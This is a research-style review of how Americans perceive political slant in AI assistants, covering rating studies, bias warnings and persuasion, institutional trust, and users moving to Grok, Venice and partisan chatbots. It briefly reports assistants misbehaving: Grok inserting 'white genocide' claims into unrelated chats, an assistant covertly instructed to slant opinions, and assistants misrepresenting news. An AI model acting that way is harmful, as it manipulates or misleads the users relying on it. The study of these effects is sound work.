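Hall, Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies, on subjects such as school vouchers, transgender rights and birthright citizenship. They then removed the models' names and had 10,007 Americans compare the answers in pairs and judge their slant. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* reports 180,126 ratings, or 18 per person. Pairing helps because a reader who suspects bias everywhere will probably be equally hard on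 both answers, so the difference between them is still informative.

*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that raters saw nearly every model as leaning left on 18 of the 30 questions, and one widely used model as leaning left on 24. On the death penalty, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba argued for abolition without mentioning victims' families or deterrence, and raters placed it on the left. They rated an answer from Amazon's Nova as fairly right-leaning and one from Google's Gemini as neutral.

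Republicans perceived a stronger slant than Democrats did, but the two groups mostly agreed on its direction. Republicans saw the models of all eight companies as left-leaning, and Democrats saw the models of seven that way. This agreement is evidence against dismissing complaints of left-wing bias as partisanship, since Democrats had little reason to invent a slant toward their own side.

Raters perceived the largest slant in OpenAI's models, about four times that of Google's, which was the smallest. On average, they could not reliably distinguish Google's and DeepSeek's models from neutral. Democrats and Republicans both perceived the second-largest left-leaning slant in the models from Musk's xAI. When Hall and colleagues repeated the exercise with models available by late summer 2025, Grok was rated furthest left.

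That result is hard to reconcile with Grok's reputation and with the results of other methods. Rozado's combined ranking from January 2025 had put Grok second among the least biased conversational models and Gemini 1.5 Pro among the most biased, almost the reverse of what the raters saw. Different model versions explain some of the contrast. The methods also measure different things. Anthropic's paired prompts, for example, test whether a model helps equally with requests from both sides. A model could pass that test and still favour one side when someone asks whether to abolish the death penalty.

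Ratings can also be insincere. *Measuring Algorithmic Partisanship via Zero-Shot Classification and Its Implications on Political Discourse* (2025) points to "expressive" responses, which people give to send a partisan message. A Republican who has heard that AI is "woke" might call any answer left-wing, and a Democrat who dislikes Musk might call any answer from Grok right-wing. Hiding the models' names makes the Democrat's reaction less likely but does little to prevent the Republican's.

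The researchers also tried to reduce perceived slant by instructing the models to take a neutral stance. The new answers contained more words such as "complex", "balance" and "sides". Raters saw less slant in these answers and thought they were better. The drop in perceived slant was largest among Republicans, who also became modestly more interested in using the models in future.

Such words might make an answer sound fair without presenting either side's case any better, and the raters' preference for the new answers doesn't rule that out. But the result counts against the idea that people mainly want to hear their own opinions. In the 2025 rerun, Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave their highest quality ratings to answers they saw as unslanted, although each party was more forgiving of a slant toward its own side.

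### Turning ratings into a score

To see why the raters' party matters, suppose 100 Democrats, 100 independents and 100 Republicans rate two answers as left-leaning, neutral or right-leaning. The net score is the percentage who choose "left-leaning" minus the percentage who choose "right-leaning", so a positive score means a perceived slant to the left.

| Raters (invented figures) | Answer A: left / neutral / right | Net score | Answer B: left / neutral / right | Net score |
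|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 35 / 55 / 10 | +25 | 10 / 75 / 15 | −5 |
| Independents | 40 / 50 / 10 | +30 | 35 / 55 / 10 | +25 |
| Republicans | 45 / 45 / 10 | +35 | 75 / 20 / 5 | +70 |
| Everyone | 40% / 50% / 10% | +30 | 40% / 50% / 10% | +30 |

The overall results are identical, but every group sees a slant in answer A, while Democrats see none in answer B. With 100 raters in a group, the margin of error on a net score is about 10 to 12 points, so the Democrats' −5 for answer B is within the margin of error, while their +25 for answer A is outside it.

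The developer could start by revising answer A, because even the people it favours notice its lean. Answer B needs a closer look, because Republicans may be objecting to an accurate but unwelcome fact, or they may have spotted an assumption that Democrats share and therefore miss. The same applies when only Democrats see a slant to the right.

A net score can also hide disagreement. If half the raters choose "left" and half choose "right", the score is zero, just as it would be if everyone chose "neutral". Developers should therefore publish the percentage of raters who chose each option as well as the score.

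### The Washington Post test

In June 2026 the *Washington Post* published a test of six models. According to Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias*, the newspaper asked the models political questions designed by researchers and told them to answer in 30 words. A reporter then recorded whether each answer included a left-leaning position, a right-leaning position or both. The table combines Mediaite's percentages with the model versions listed in The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. The last column is the left-only share minus the right-only share.

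| Model | Left only | Right only | Both | Left minus right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-5.5 | 80% | 3% | 17% | +77 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% | 7% | 23% | +63 |
| Gab Arya | 50% | 3% | 47% | +47 |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% | 0% | 57% | +43 |
| xAI Grok 4.3 | 40% | 33% | 27% | +7 |
| Google Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 0% | 93% | +7 |

Grok and Gemini have the same net score for opposite reasons. Gemini nearly always gave both sides, while Grok usually took one side, though not always the same one. A user who asked Grok a single question would usually have got a one-sided answer, even though Mediaite calls both assistants "by far the most balanced". The Decoder reports that on trans rights Grok took only the right-leaning position, which matched Musk's own.

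The main objection is that the 30-word limit produced much of the slant. A model with room for only one argument can't present both sides, and most users don't impose such a limit. When a critic reran the test on GPT-5.5 with the original instructions, the results were close to the newspaper's. Removing the word limit lowered the share of left-only answers to 62%, and also removing the other style instructions, such as writing at a ninth-grade level, lowered it to 34%. For Claude Opus 4.8, the same changes lowered the share from 38% to 17% and then to 9%.

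The critic also questioned what the test counted as a right-wing answer. One question was whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory, and most Republicans would not say yes. Only Gemini offered an argument for conquest, so it was credited with balance for defending a fringe position. When the critic kept only questions on which at least 30% of each party held the view assigned to that party, GPT-5.5's left-only share fell to 16% and Claude's to zero.

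These objections greatly reduce the measured slant but don't eliminate it. Using stricter criteria, the critic still rated 67% of GPT-5.5's remaining answers at least somewhat left of centre, though only 11% were solidly left. For Claude, 16% were at least somewhat left of centre. The critic used other AI models to score the answers, so it is again uncertain whether readers would agree. The original test still helps show which argument a model gives when it has room for only one, as it might in a spoken reply.

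The newspaper acknowledged that political topics rarely divide neatly by party, and said it had checked that the models answered consistently. But a word limit could produce the same lopsided answer every time, so this check doesn't resolve the objection about length. Google and Anthropic told the newspaper that they design their models to treat political views fairly. OpenAI, SpaceX (which now offers Grok), DeepSeek and Gab did not respond to its requests for comment.

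### When an answer looks slanted but is right

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall mostly chose questions that depend on values, which facts alone can't settle. On other contested questions, a large group rejects the expert consensus. Childhood vaccines don't cause autism, and that would still be true if most raters thought the statement was left-wing. Nuclear power causes far fewer deaths than coal for the same amount of electricity, though some people on the left might hear that as an industry talking point. A developer who only minimised perceived slant would have to weaken both statements.

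An answer can also seem neutral and be wrong. In February 2024 a user asked Gemini whether Musk's memes or Hitler had harmed society more, and Gemini left it to each individual to decide. Hall uses this case to argue that models should set out the trade-offs when a question depends on values but state the conclusion when the evidence is overwhelming. Readers may miss a slant when an answer leaves out an argument they have never heard. Hall also warns that neutral answers may favour the status quo, which people who want change could reasonably consider a slant.

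### Why single answers may not predict long-term trust

A model that is balanced in its first reply may not stay balanced in the long conversations of someone who uses it for months, pushes back and asks follow-up questions. The AI firm Vetto tested this with a simulated user in conversations of 26 to 30 messages and had four models judge the results. Grok 4.3 passed 72% of the time on the first attempt, Claude Opus 4.8 57%, GPT-5.5 34% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 30%. Gemini, which gave both sides most often in the *Washington Post* test, came last. This suggests that a ranking based on short answers may not hold up in longer use, though Vetto's judges were AI models, so the test measured slant rather than people's perception of it.

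Regular users also know whose assistant they are using. They may have read about its owner, caught it in a mistake or come to depend on it for work, and any of these could affect their trust more than a slight lean in its answers. A lean too small to notice in one answer might become obvious after fifty. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall asked people about future use but did not track whether they later used the assistants.

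A left–right scale can also miss what bothers people. Ceren Budak, who studies digital platforms, warns in the University of Michigan School of Information's *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* that companies' decisions can introduce biases beyond party politics.

### A procedure for measuring perceived slant

1. **Choose real questions.** Take them from what users ask, with personal details removed, or ask survey respondents what they would ask. Keep the original wording. Before collecting any answers, separate questions about values from those with an expert consensus. Include some on which the developer or a government has an interest, such as whether to break up large technology companies.
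2. **Collect ordinary answers.** Use the assistant's default behaviour, with no word limit, and ask each question several times because answers vary. Add some longer conversations.
3. **Recruit by party and by institutional trust.** Include people who lean toward neither party, and enough people with low and high trust in science, the press and government within each party. Measure that trust before anyone reads an answer. About 400 raters in a group would bring the margin of error on a net score down to roughly 6 points.
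4. **Hide the brand.** Remove names and other clues, and show the answers in random order. Then show the same answers with the brand visible to a separate, randomly chosen group. The difference between the groups measures the effect of the name.
5. **Ask separate questions.** Ask which way the answer leans, whether it is accurate, what it leaves out and whose interests it serves. Only the question about interests measures perceived capture. Have specialists check the facts independently.
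6. **Repeat for each model version.** MIT researchers queried 12 models almost daily for four months before the 2024 US election, as MIT CSAIL's *Peering inside political AI* describes, and Kulp (2025), in *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses*, reports that the traits models associated with the candidates shifted over that time. Ask the same core questions each time, and mix in some answers from the previous version. If raters now judge those old answers differently, public opinion has changed as well as, or instead of, the model.

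## What belief in a biased assistant costs

An assistant is less persuasive to people who believe it is biased against their party, even when it is right. The best evidence is an American experiment in which a short warning about such bias made ChatGPT about a quarter less persuasive. It is much less certain whether the belief also lowers trust in the experts whose conclusions an assistant repeats. No published experiment seems to have tested this directly, so the closest evidence concerns organisations that took political sides, such as scientific journals.

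### A warning about ChatGPT

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, studied 2,144 Americans who disagreed with most academic economists on at least one of six subjects. Some believed, for example, that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing, that tax cuts pay for themselves, or that an immigrant who takes a job leaves one fewer for a citizen. The six beliefs are not all associated with one party, and 93% of people in the initial survey held at least one of them.

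Each participant discussed one such belief with ChatGPT for three rounds. The researchers had instructed the model, GPT-4.1, to argue for the economists' view as persuasively as it could without inventing evidence. Before the conversation, they randomly assigned participants to see one of four screens:

- **No message.** This control group saw only a waiting screen.
- **A general caution.** It explained that no AI system is perfectly neutral, that developers try to reduce bias, and that answers are "helpful tools rather than definitive sources of truth".
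- **A mild partisan warning.** Republicans read that ChatGPT's training text leaned left and that its answers might too. Democrats read that both leaned right.
- **A strong partisan warning.** This added facts about Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and a photograph of him with a politician from the other party. Republicans learned that he had donated $200,000 to help re-elect Joe Biden, and Democrats that he had given $1 million to Donald Trump's inaugural fund.

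Participants rated their agreement with the mistaken belief from 0 to 4 before and after the conversation. Average agreement fell by 1.20 points in the control group, 0.93 after the mild warning and 0.86 after the strong one. The share of persuasion lost to the strong warning was therefore:

(1.20 − 0.86) / 1.20 = 28%

The margin of error runs from 16% to 40%. The mild warning caused a 23% reduction, and the general caution had no detectable effect. The strong warning also reduced the share of people who gave up their belief completely, from 34.4% to 22.1%.

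Mentioning Altman's politics added little to the warning's effect. The mild warning, which described the bias as possibly inadvertent and did not mention anyone's motives, accounted for most of the loss in persuasiveness. Believing that an assistant is slanted therefore seems to be enough to make it less persuasive, even without believing that it serves somebody. However, the researchers asked participants which way ChatGPT leaned but not whose interests it served, so the results don't rule out that participants inferred a motive anyway.

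People who saw the strong warning stayed engaged. They wrote more and argued back more than the control group, and they were no more dismissive. Another AI model judged how argumentative and dismissive they were, and its judgements can differ from those of human readers. The difference in length comes from a word count, so it doesn't depend on the model's judgement.

The effect was slightly larger among Democrats, perhaps because more Republicans already thought ChatGPT was biased against them, but it did not differ significantly between the parties. Strong partisans reacted much like weak ones, and people who already trusted AI reacted much like those who didn't. But the researchers made everyone choose the party they felt closer to, so the results can't show how people who reject both parties would react. The results also can't show what happens when people suspect an assistant of serving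 a company or a foreign government.

The strong warning also reduced support for politicians using AI to learn about policy by 0.24 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers normally vary. It reduced willingness to use ChatGPT again to challenge one's own opinions by 0.20, and trust in chatbots to give reliable information by 0.10, which is a small change.

DiGiuseppe and Robison varied what people were told about the assistant, not what it wrote. Their result therefore shows the damage done by an accusation of bias, and a slant that users notice for themselves could do more or less. They also measured the effect in a single conversation, minutes after the warning, with paid participants and a model instructed to persuade.

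People may rarely have such conversations in ordinary life. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 registered voters an assistant to use for about three months. After the first four weeks, the assistant began arguing against one group's opinions of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Eight weeks of this moved their opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while one openly persuasive conversation moved another group's by 0.36. The covert arguments had little chance to work, since 40% of the people meant to receive them never had a conversation that mentioned basic income.

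A 28% loss may therefore matter less in everyday use than it does in a survey. The loss could also fade as people get used to an assistant. Velez and colleagues built an assistant, and average trust in it rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale during the first four weeks, before any covert persuasion began. But the researchers paid people to use it, and nobody was accusing it of bias.

### From the assistant to the institution

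DiGiuseppe and Robison did not ask participants how much they trusted economists after the conversation. Their finding about politicians is closer to being about an institution, but it concerns whether politicians should consult AI, not whether people trust politicians.

Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) measured trust in government in a British experiment, reported in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*. The 1,198 participants read about tax, welfare and bail decisions that officials made either alone or with AI. When the description of AI covered only its benefits, average trust in government rose from 3.21 to 3.71. Participants' sense that they were losing control over government decisions also rose, by 0.36 points on a seven-point scale.

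Some participants also read about a risk, such as officials becoming dependent on AI or citizens being unable to challenge its decisions. They trusted government less than people who read about human officials did, and their sense of lost control rose from 4.14 to about 5.4. None of the descriptions mentioned political bias. A city or health service could therefore lose trust over an assistant that nobody considers partisan, because residents can't contest what it tells them. If it surveyed residents only about trust, it could also miss a growing sense of lost control.

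Scientific journals are a closer parallel to perceived capture, because some have openly taken sides. *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president in 2020. The following summer, half of a sample of 4,260 Americans read a summary of the endorsement, and the other half read about the journal's new visual design (Zhang, 2023, *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*).

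The endorsement lowered Trump supporters' confidence that *Nature* was well informed (by 0.85 standard deviations) and unbiased (by 0.63). When Zhang offered everyone articles about how well vaccines worked against new COVID-19 variants, 37.1% of Trump supporters in the comparison group asked for the article from *Nature*. The endorsement reduced that share by 14.2 percentage points, or 38%. Biden supporters' trust rose only slightly, and there was little sign that the endorsement changed anyone's opinion of the candidates.

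Trump supporters also lost some trust in American scientists in general. Their confidence that scientists were informed fell by 0.13 standard deviations, about 15% of the corresponding loss for *Nature*, and their confidence that scientists were unbiased fell by 0.16, about 25% of the corresponding loss. *A Reproduction of "Political Endorsement by Nature and Trust in Scientific Expertise"* (Papadopoulos, Karatzas and Martin, 2024) reanalysed the data and confirmed the harm to the journal but found weaker evidence that it spread to other scientists.

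Later experiments make the spread more plausible. *Presidential candidate endorsements by scientific journals decrease trust in science* (2026) reports three experiments with 6,281 participants in total. Trust in science fell after people read journals' endorsements, mainly among moderates and conservatives. Pielke writes in *The Price of Partisan Advocacy by Science Institutions* that the 2020 endorsements also increased belief in conspiracies about COVID-19.

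Those journals all favoured Democrats, so the results could reflect conservatives' dislike of the other side. Clark, Isch and colleagues (2023), in *Politicization Undermines Trust in Institutions, Even Among the Ideologically Aligned Public*, tested endorsements of candidates from both parties. They invented an organisation of park rangers, whom Americans generally trust and see as unpolitical, and told some participants that it had endorsed Biden or Trump. Both endorsements greatly reduced trust in the organisation, and people tended to trust it less even when it backed the candidate they preferred. Trust in park rangers in general also fell, though the drop after the Biden endorsement was small enough to be due to chance.

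In another experiment, the researchers invented a society of economics professors that invited a former governor to speak and then discussed how the governor's party should influence its research. Trust in the society and in economists generally fell whichever party it was. In a different version, the society announced measures to keep politics out of its work. Participants considered that version less political but did not trust it, or economists, any more than before. An AI developer that announces its neutrality may likewise seem less political without gaining trust.

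Clark and colleagues also surveyed Americans about 40 real institutions. The more people thought political values affected an institution's work, the less they trusted it, with a correlation of −0.76. Average trust had no clear relation to how liberal or conservative people thought the staff were, although individuals trusted institutions more when they thought the staff shared their politics. This resembles the difference between perceived slant and perceived capture, and suggests that people may tolerate an institution's political lean if they don't believe it interferes with its work.

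All these experiments probably overstate how much an assistant could lower trust in the experts it quotes. *Nature* is part of science, and a society of economists consists of economists, but ChatGPT belongs to neither profession. The strong warning about ChatGPT lowered trust in chatbots by only 0.10 standard deviations. If between 15% and 25% of that loss passed to economists, the same share as passed from *Nature* to scientists, trust in economists would fall by about 0.02 standard deviations. A simple experiment would need roughly 39,000 people in each of two groups to have a good chance of detecting so small a change, so a survey experiment of ordinary size could easily miss it. The estimate is rough, and many conversations could add up to a larger effect.

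People may also judge an expert and an AI separately. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026) describes an experiment in which a human adviser lost trust by making errors, and whether or how an AI stepped in made no significant difference. However, that AI had no reputation for bias.

If distrust does spread, it could last for months. *Dynamic Landscape of Institutional Trust* analyses surveys of 26,423 Americans between April 2020 and January 2023. After the 2020 election, Republicans lost trust in the presidency and later in scientists, the media and public institutions, while Democrats gained trust in all of them. The effects lasted up to a year. Republicans also shifted some of their trust to the police and people they knew personally. But an AI assistant is much less prominent than a president, and disputes over the pandemic could explain part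 of the pattern.

Suspicion may also spread from one assistant to its competitors. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) found in 13 studies that people generalise more broadly from the failures of government AI systems than from those of human officials. The studies did not test political bias, but a developer could plausibly lose trust because of a rival's slanted answers.

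### Reaching people whom experts can't

An assistant could also do the opposite and get people who distrust experts to listen to them. Experts struggle to do this themselves. CIDRAP's *US political conservatives have deep, unbudging suspicion of science, survey suggests* describes a survey of 7,800 Americans that tested five ways of raising conservatives' trust in scientists. The headline suggests that they had little effect.

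AI has done better at changing particular beliefs. Velez and colleagues cite nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations. People who believe in a conspiracy often think that officials or scientists are part of it, so officials and scientists probably could not have persuaded some of the people in these trials.

This success may not be due to the speaker being an AI. DiGiuseppe and Robison cite research by Esther Boissin and colleagues (2025) in which such conversations reduced conspiracy beliefs even when people thought they were talking to a human. A patient, well-informed doctor might therefore do equally well, but few doctors have time to debate every sceptic, and a sceptic may not want to debate a doctor.

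Direct comparisons of AI and human sources give conflicting results. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed reasoning questions with an adviser and then answered again. They relied on AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), by contrast, people gave comments labelled as human an average trust rating of 3.69, compared with 2.88 for those labelled as AI. Comments with no label averaged 2.71, so the human label seems to have raised trust, while the AI label made no clear difference.

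The two studies measured different things. People may follow an AI that argues well even if they wouldn't say they trust it, just as many Americans use chatbots whose makers they distrust. The human advisers in the first study were other participants, not experts. To learn whether assistants reach people whom experts can't, researchers would need to recruit people who distrust, say, medical researchers. They could then attribute the same argument either to a doctor or to an assistant quoting the doctor, and measure trust in medical researchers afterwards.

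So far, there is stronger evidence that assistants can persuade people of an expert conclusion than that they discredit the experts. Even after the strong warning, participants in the ChatGPT experiment moved 0.86 points towards the economists' view. But people can accept a conclusion without trusting those who reached it. Someone could decide, for example, that rent control reduces the supply of housing and still think that economists work for landlords.

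The advantage may also shrink. Most of that experiment's control group had no strong opinion about ChatGPT's politics. If politicians and rival companies persuade more users that assistants take sides, more of them will start conversations with the suspicion that the researchers had to create. Some may turn to assistants that match their politics.

### When distrust protects users

Lower persuasion is a cost only if the assistant is right, and there is good reason to doubt that it always is. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union and public broadcasters in 18 countries, found that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity routinely misrepresented news. A reader who sees a broadcaster misquoted might wrongly blame the broadcaster. In May 2025, as Velez and colleagues recall, Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations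 about baseball and sinus treatments, which gave people reason to distrust it whatever their politics.

Distrust of the experts behind an answer can be reasonable too. *The Strange New Politics of Science*, in Issues in Science and Technology, points to a growing wariness of powerful institutions that seem unresponsive, or even hostile, to people's concerns, and rejects the idea that people distrust science simply because they lack information. A more persuasive assistant would not address that complaint, and might make it worse if people felt the institutions had found a new way to lecture them.

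People also need some protection from confident errors. Jones and colleagues programmed some AI advisers to always argue for the right answer and others to always argue for the wrong one. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they trusted the accurate advisers 67% of the time and the inaccurate ones 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the inaccurate advisers persuaded participants 48% of the time, and the accurate ones did no better. Political questions rarely have a correct answer that users can check, so users may go on believing an assistant that is consistently wrong.

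A blanket warning is crude protection because it makes people resist good arguments as well as bad ones. Suppose an assistant tries to change people's minds in 1,000 conversations and is right in 900 of them. Suppose also that true and false arguments are equally persuasive, which is roughly what Jones and colleagues found except among people who were already very confident. In the ChatGPT experiment, 34.4% of people given no warning gave up their belief, compared with 22.1% of those given the strong warning. The table applies these rates to the 1,000 conversations.

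| Invented example | No warning | Strong warning | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People persuaded of something true | 310 | 199 | 111 fewer |
| People persuaded of something false | 34 | 22 | 12 fewer |

The warning would prevent 12 errors but also 111 corrections. If the assistant were right only half the time, the warning would prevent as many errors as corrections, and if it were right less often, the warning would do more good than harm. The balance also depends on the stakes, since one false belief about a medicine could matter more than many true ones about trade deficits.

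The real balance could be better than this, because people who saw the strong warning argued more. If arguing helps them spot weak evidence, they might resist false claims more than true ones. DiGiuseppe and Robison couldn't test this because their assistant always defended the economists' view. A follow-up experiment could have the assistant argue for a true claim with some people and a false one with others, and warn half of each group.

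Fear of hidden manipulation may be less justified than fear of error. The covert arguments about basic income would have moved a hypothetical vote by about one percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero. But the same researchers paid people to discuss social media with an assistant secretly instructed to present it favourably. Opinions moved by 0.17 standard deviations, and more than half of that shift remained three weeks later. A company wanting to influence users would therefore do better to slant its assistant's answers to questions they already ask than to have the assistant bring up politics unprompted.

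Questions of value, such as whether abortion should be legal, have no correct answer for an assistant to persuade people of. A user who resists its opinion on them loses nothing, and a developer has no reason to count that resistance as a harm. Users are harmed when they suspect the assistant of bias and therefore reject facts about abortion law or medical risks that they need to decide for themselves.

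## Who leaves for alternative and "unfiltered" assistants

Few Americans seem to have switched AI assistants because they thought theirs was biased. Grok is by far the most popular of the assistants sold as alternatives to the mainstream ones, but it has fewer than a fifth as many American users as ChatGPT. Much of Grok's use has little to do with politics. On the left, a campaign called QuitGPT claims 2.5 million supporters, but that figure includes people who only shared a post about it.

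In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that unhappy customers can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. A firm notices when customers leave but may not learn why. It can learn what is wrong from complaints, though these are easier to ignore. Hirschman warned that the customers who care most about quality may leave first, and the firm then loses its most useful complaints. If the users who cared most about political fairness all left ChatGPT for Grok, OpenAI would receive fewer complaints and might conclude that its answers had improved.

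Many people neither leave nor complain, which may be why Democrats use chatbots about as much as Republicans despite having less confidence in AI companies.

### Four kinds of alternative

Grok is an AI assistant from Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX. Musk markets it as truth-seeking and, according to Futurism, as the "anti-woke" alternative to ChatGPT. People can use it in its own app or inside X, where anyone can tag it in a post and get a public reply.

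Companies market partisan-branded assistants to one political side. These assistants include Gab's Arya, Truth Social's Truth Search and Gippr, which the makers of a conservative web browser launched in 2023 and named after Ronald Reagan. FOX Business' *New conservative AI chatbot drops, named after President Reagan* gives founder Jeff Bermant's reasons. He had asked ChatGPT whether elementary schools should teach children about transgender identity, and found the answers unacceptable. In FOX Business' test, Gippr praised Trump and described Joe Biden as a figurehead for the progressive left.

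Venice is an "unfiltered" assistant, one whose makers advertise fewer refusals and less editorial control. It offers more than 200 models, removes many of the usual content filters, and stores conversations on the user's device. The cryptocurrency entrepreneur Erik Voorhees founded it with Jesse Proudman in 2024. In July 2026 it raised $65 million at a $1 billion valuation (SiliconANGLE, *Venice raises $65M at $1B valuation for private, uncensored AI*, 2026).

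The last kind is an open-weight model that someone has altered to refuse less. Anyone can download, run and alter an open-weight model. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 of these altered models published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and March 2026. People can run them on their own computers without an account, so their users are the hardest to count.

The table compares Grok and Venice with ChatGPT. The American figures come from Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026), an Ipsos survey (2026) run with the research group Epoch AI, and the market research firm EMI Research Solutions (2025). The worldwide figures are the companies' own. EconoTimes' *SpaceX Filing Put Grok AI Features at 117 Million Users in March* (2026) reports SpaceX's figure, and Hale's *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for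 first time* (2026) reports OpenAI's.

| Who was counted | Alternative | ChatGPT | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US adults who ever use it | Grok: 8% | 44% | Pew Research Center, February 2026 |
| Survey respondents who used it in the past 30 days | Grok: 8% | 51% | EMI Research Solutions, late 2025 |
| US adults who used it in the past week | Grok: 5% | 31% | Ipsos, March 2026 |
| US adults who pay for a subscription themselves | Grok: 1% | 4% | Ipsos, March 2026 |
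| Monthly users worldwide | Grok features: 117 million | over 1 billion | EconoTimes; Hale |
| Registered users (Venice) or monthly users (ChatGPT) | Venice: over 3.5 million | over 1 billion | SiliconANGLE; Hale |

The last row overstates Venice's popularity because its 3.5 million registered users include people who signed up once and never came back. Even if all of them were active, Venice would have fewer than four users for every thousand that ChatGPT has.

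Ipsos did not list Venice, Arya, Truth Search or Gippr by name, but only 2% of adults reported using any unlisted service in the past week, so the combined share for all four was roughly 2% at most. Some people may have used one without remembering its name, but the true share would have to be several times higher to match even Grok's.

Arya has also been active on X, where Gab began inviting people to tag it in July 2025. *Gab AI* (2025), by Blue Square Alliance Against Hate, a group that campaigns against antisemitism, counted over 92,000 posts tagging Arya in the first few weeks. The group also counted over 44 million posts tagging Grok since March 2025. The longer period for Grok is not nearly enough to explain the more than 400-fold difference.

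### How much of the demand is political

Part of Grok's reach comes from its place inside X. SpaceX's figure of 117 million, up from 89 million at the end of 2025, covers people who use "Grok AI features", some of whom may never have chosen Grok over another assistant. Social Media Today (2026) calculates that this is equivalent to about 21% of X's 550 million users. Ipsos asked Grok users how they had reached it, with options that included threads on X and X's automatic summaries, but didn't publish the answers because only 91 people in the sample had used Grok. Answers to the same question about Gemini show how much bundling can matter, since 47% of its users had seen an AI summary in ordinary Google results.

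Few people pay for Grok. Chowdhry (2026) reports in *SpaceX* that about 1.9 million people had premium subscriptions to Grok or X, under 2% of the monthly users. Some of those subscribers presumably wanted X's other benefits.

The things people associate with Grok are mostly not political either. *Grok's Awareness Is Rising Fast, But Conversion Is Not* (Morning Consult, 2026) measured the occasions on which consumers think of each assistant. Relative to its size, Grok did best on boredom relief, trip planning, dating advice and children's homework. In January it also did better than its size would predict on researching topics, but it had lost that advantage by May. Over the same months, its use rose by 3 points among AI users with household incomes under $50,000 and fell by 7 points among those with $100,000 or more. Price may be part of the reason, though Morning Consult attributes the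 shift to Grok's casual image. None of the listed occasions is political, so the memo can't show how many people chose Grok because they thought other assistants were biased.

Requests on X are a little closer to politics. *Grok in the Wild* (2026), a three-month study of Grok on X, classified 51% of its interactions as information seeking, 21.7% as fact-checking and 12.8% as requests for opinions or advice. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) classified only 7.6% of interactions with Grok and the rival assistant Perplexity as fact-checking, probably because it used a narrower definition. It still found 1.67 million English-language fact-checking requests between February and September 2025, mainly about politics, economics and current events.

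Fact-check requests are the clearest sign of sorting by party. According to *@Grok Is This True?*, people who asked Grok for a fact-check were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while the opposite was true of Perplexity. Both assistants were available on X, so the political makeup of X's users can't explain the difference. But people who ask for fact-checks are a minority of Grok's users on X, and the rest may be less partisan.

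Grok use also differs by sex. In Pew Research Center's *Men are more likely than women to report using Gemini* (2026), 11% of men and 4% of women use Grok, whereas ChatGPT is equally popular with both. Grok use is 9% to 10% across age groups under 50 and 3% among adults 65 and over.

A survey by EMI Research Solutions gives no sign that conservatives are abandoning mainstream assistants. It found that 56% of Republicans had used ChatGPT in the past 30 days, compared with 51% of Democrats and 49% of independents. The levels are uncertain, because ChatGPT use ranged from 36% to 71% depending on which company supplied the respondents. The party gap could also reflect income, since richer respondents used ChatGPT more.

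People who chose "other" as their political affiliation were the least likely to use ChatGPT, at 36%, and 44% of them had used none of the listed assistants. Suspicion could be keeping some of these people away from AI altogether. A company that studied only its former customers would miss them.

Venice appeals to a different concern. Voorhees talks about protecting people from "mass surveillance and censorship", but Proudman's examples are about privacy: medical questions, legal problems, job negotiations and relationship advice that a breach or subpoena could expose. Someone who uses Venice to ask about a divorce may have no objection to ChatGPT's politics. Others may want sexual or violent fiction that mainstream assistants restrict. Venice's total of registered users doesn't separate these groups, so an increase in sign-ups is weak evidence of political distrust.

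A developer who wants to know why people leave could ask them when they cancel. The survey should list political slant, price, privacy, refusals and quality as possible reasons, with refusals separate from slant because someone who objects to refusals may have been trying to write a horror story. It should also ask which assistant they are moving to.

### QuitGPT and departures from the left

The QuitGPT campaign began after public records showed that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to MAGA Inc., a political committee that supports Trump. The campaign's organisers call themselves "democracy activists" and accuse OpenAI's leaders of "cozying up to Trump", according to The Daily Star's *OpenAI faces backlash over Pentagon deal; QuitGPT movement arises*. It grew rapidly in early 2026, when OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon after Anthropic had refused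 to lift its safeguards.

The organisers' counts cover more than cancellations. TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott* reported an early count of more than 17,000 sign-ups. Farrant (2026), in *'Cancel ChatGPT'*, reported that by 2 March the campaign was claiming more than 1.5 million people had "taken action", which included sharing boycott messages as well as cancelling. FOX 13's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* later reported a claim of 2.5 million, which again included people who had cancelled, pledged to stop or shared the news. But Communicate Online's *OpenAI faces boycott after Pentagon AI deal* described all 2.5 million as having pledged to stop using OpenAI's services.

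ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users at the time, so it would have lost less than 0.3% of them if all 2.5 million supporters had left. American users may be a fairer comparison. If every supporter were an American adult who used ChatGPT, they would make up roughly 2% of American adult users, enough for a company to notice. The number who actually left must be smaller.

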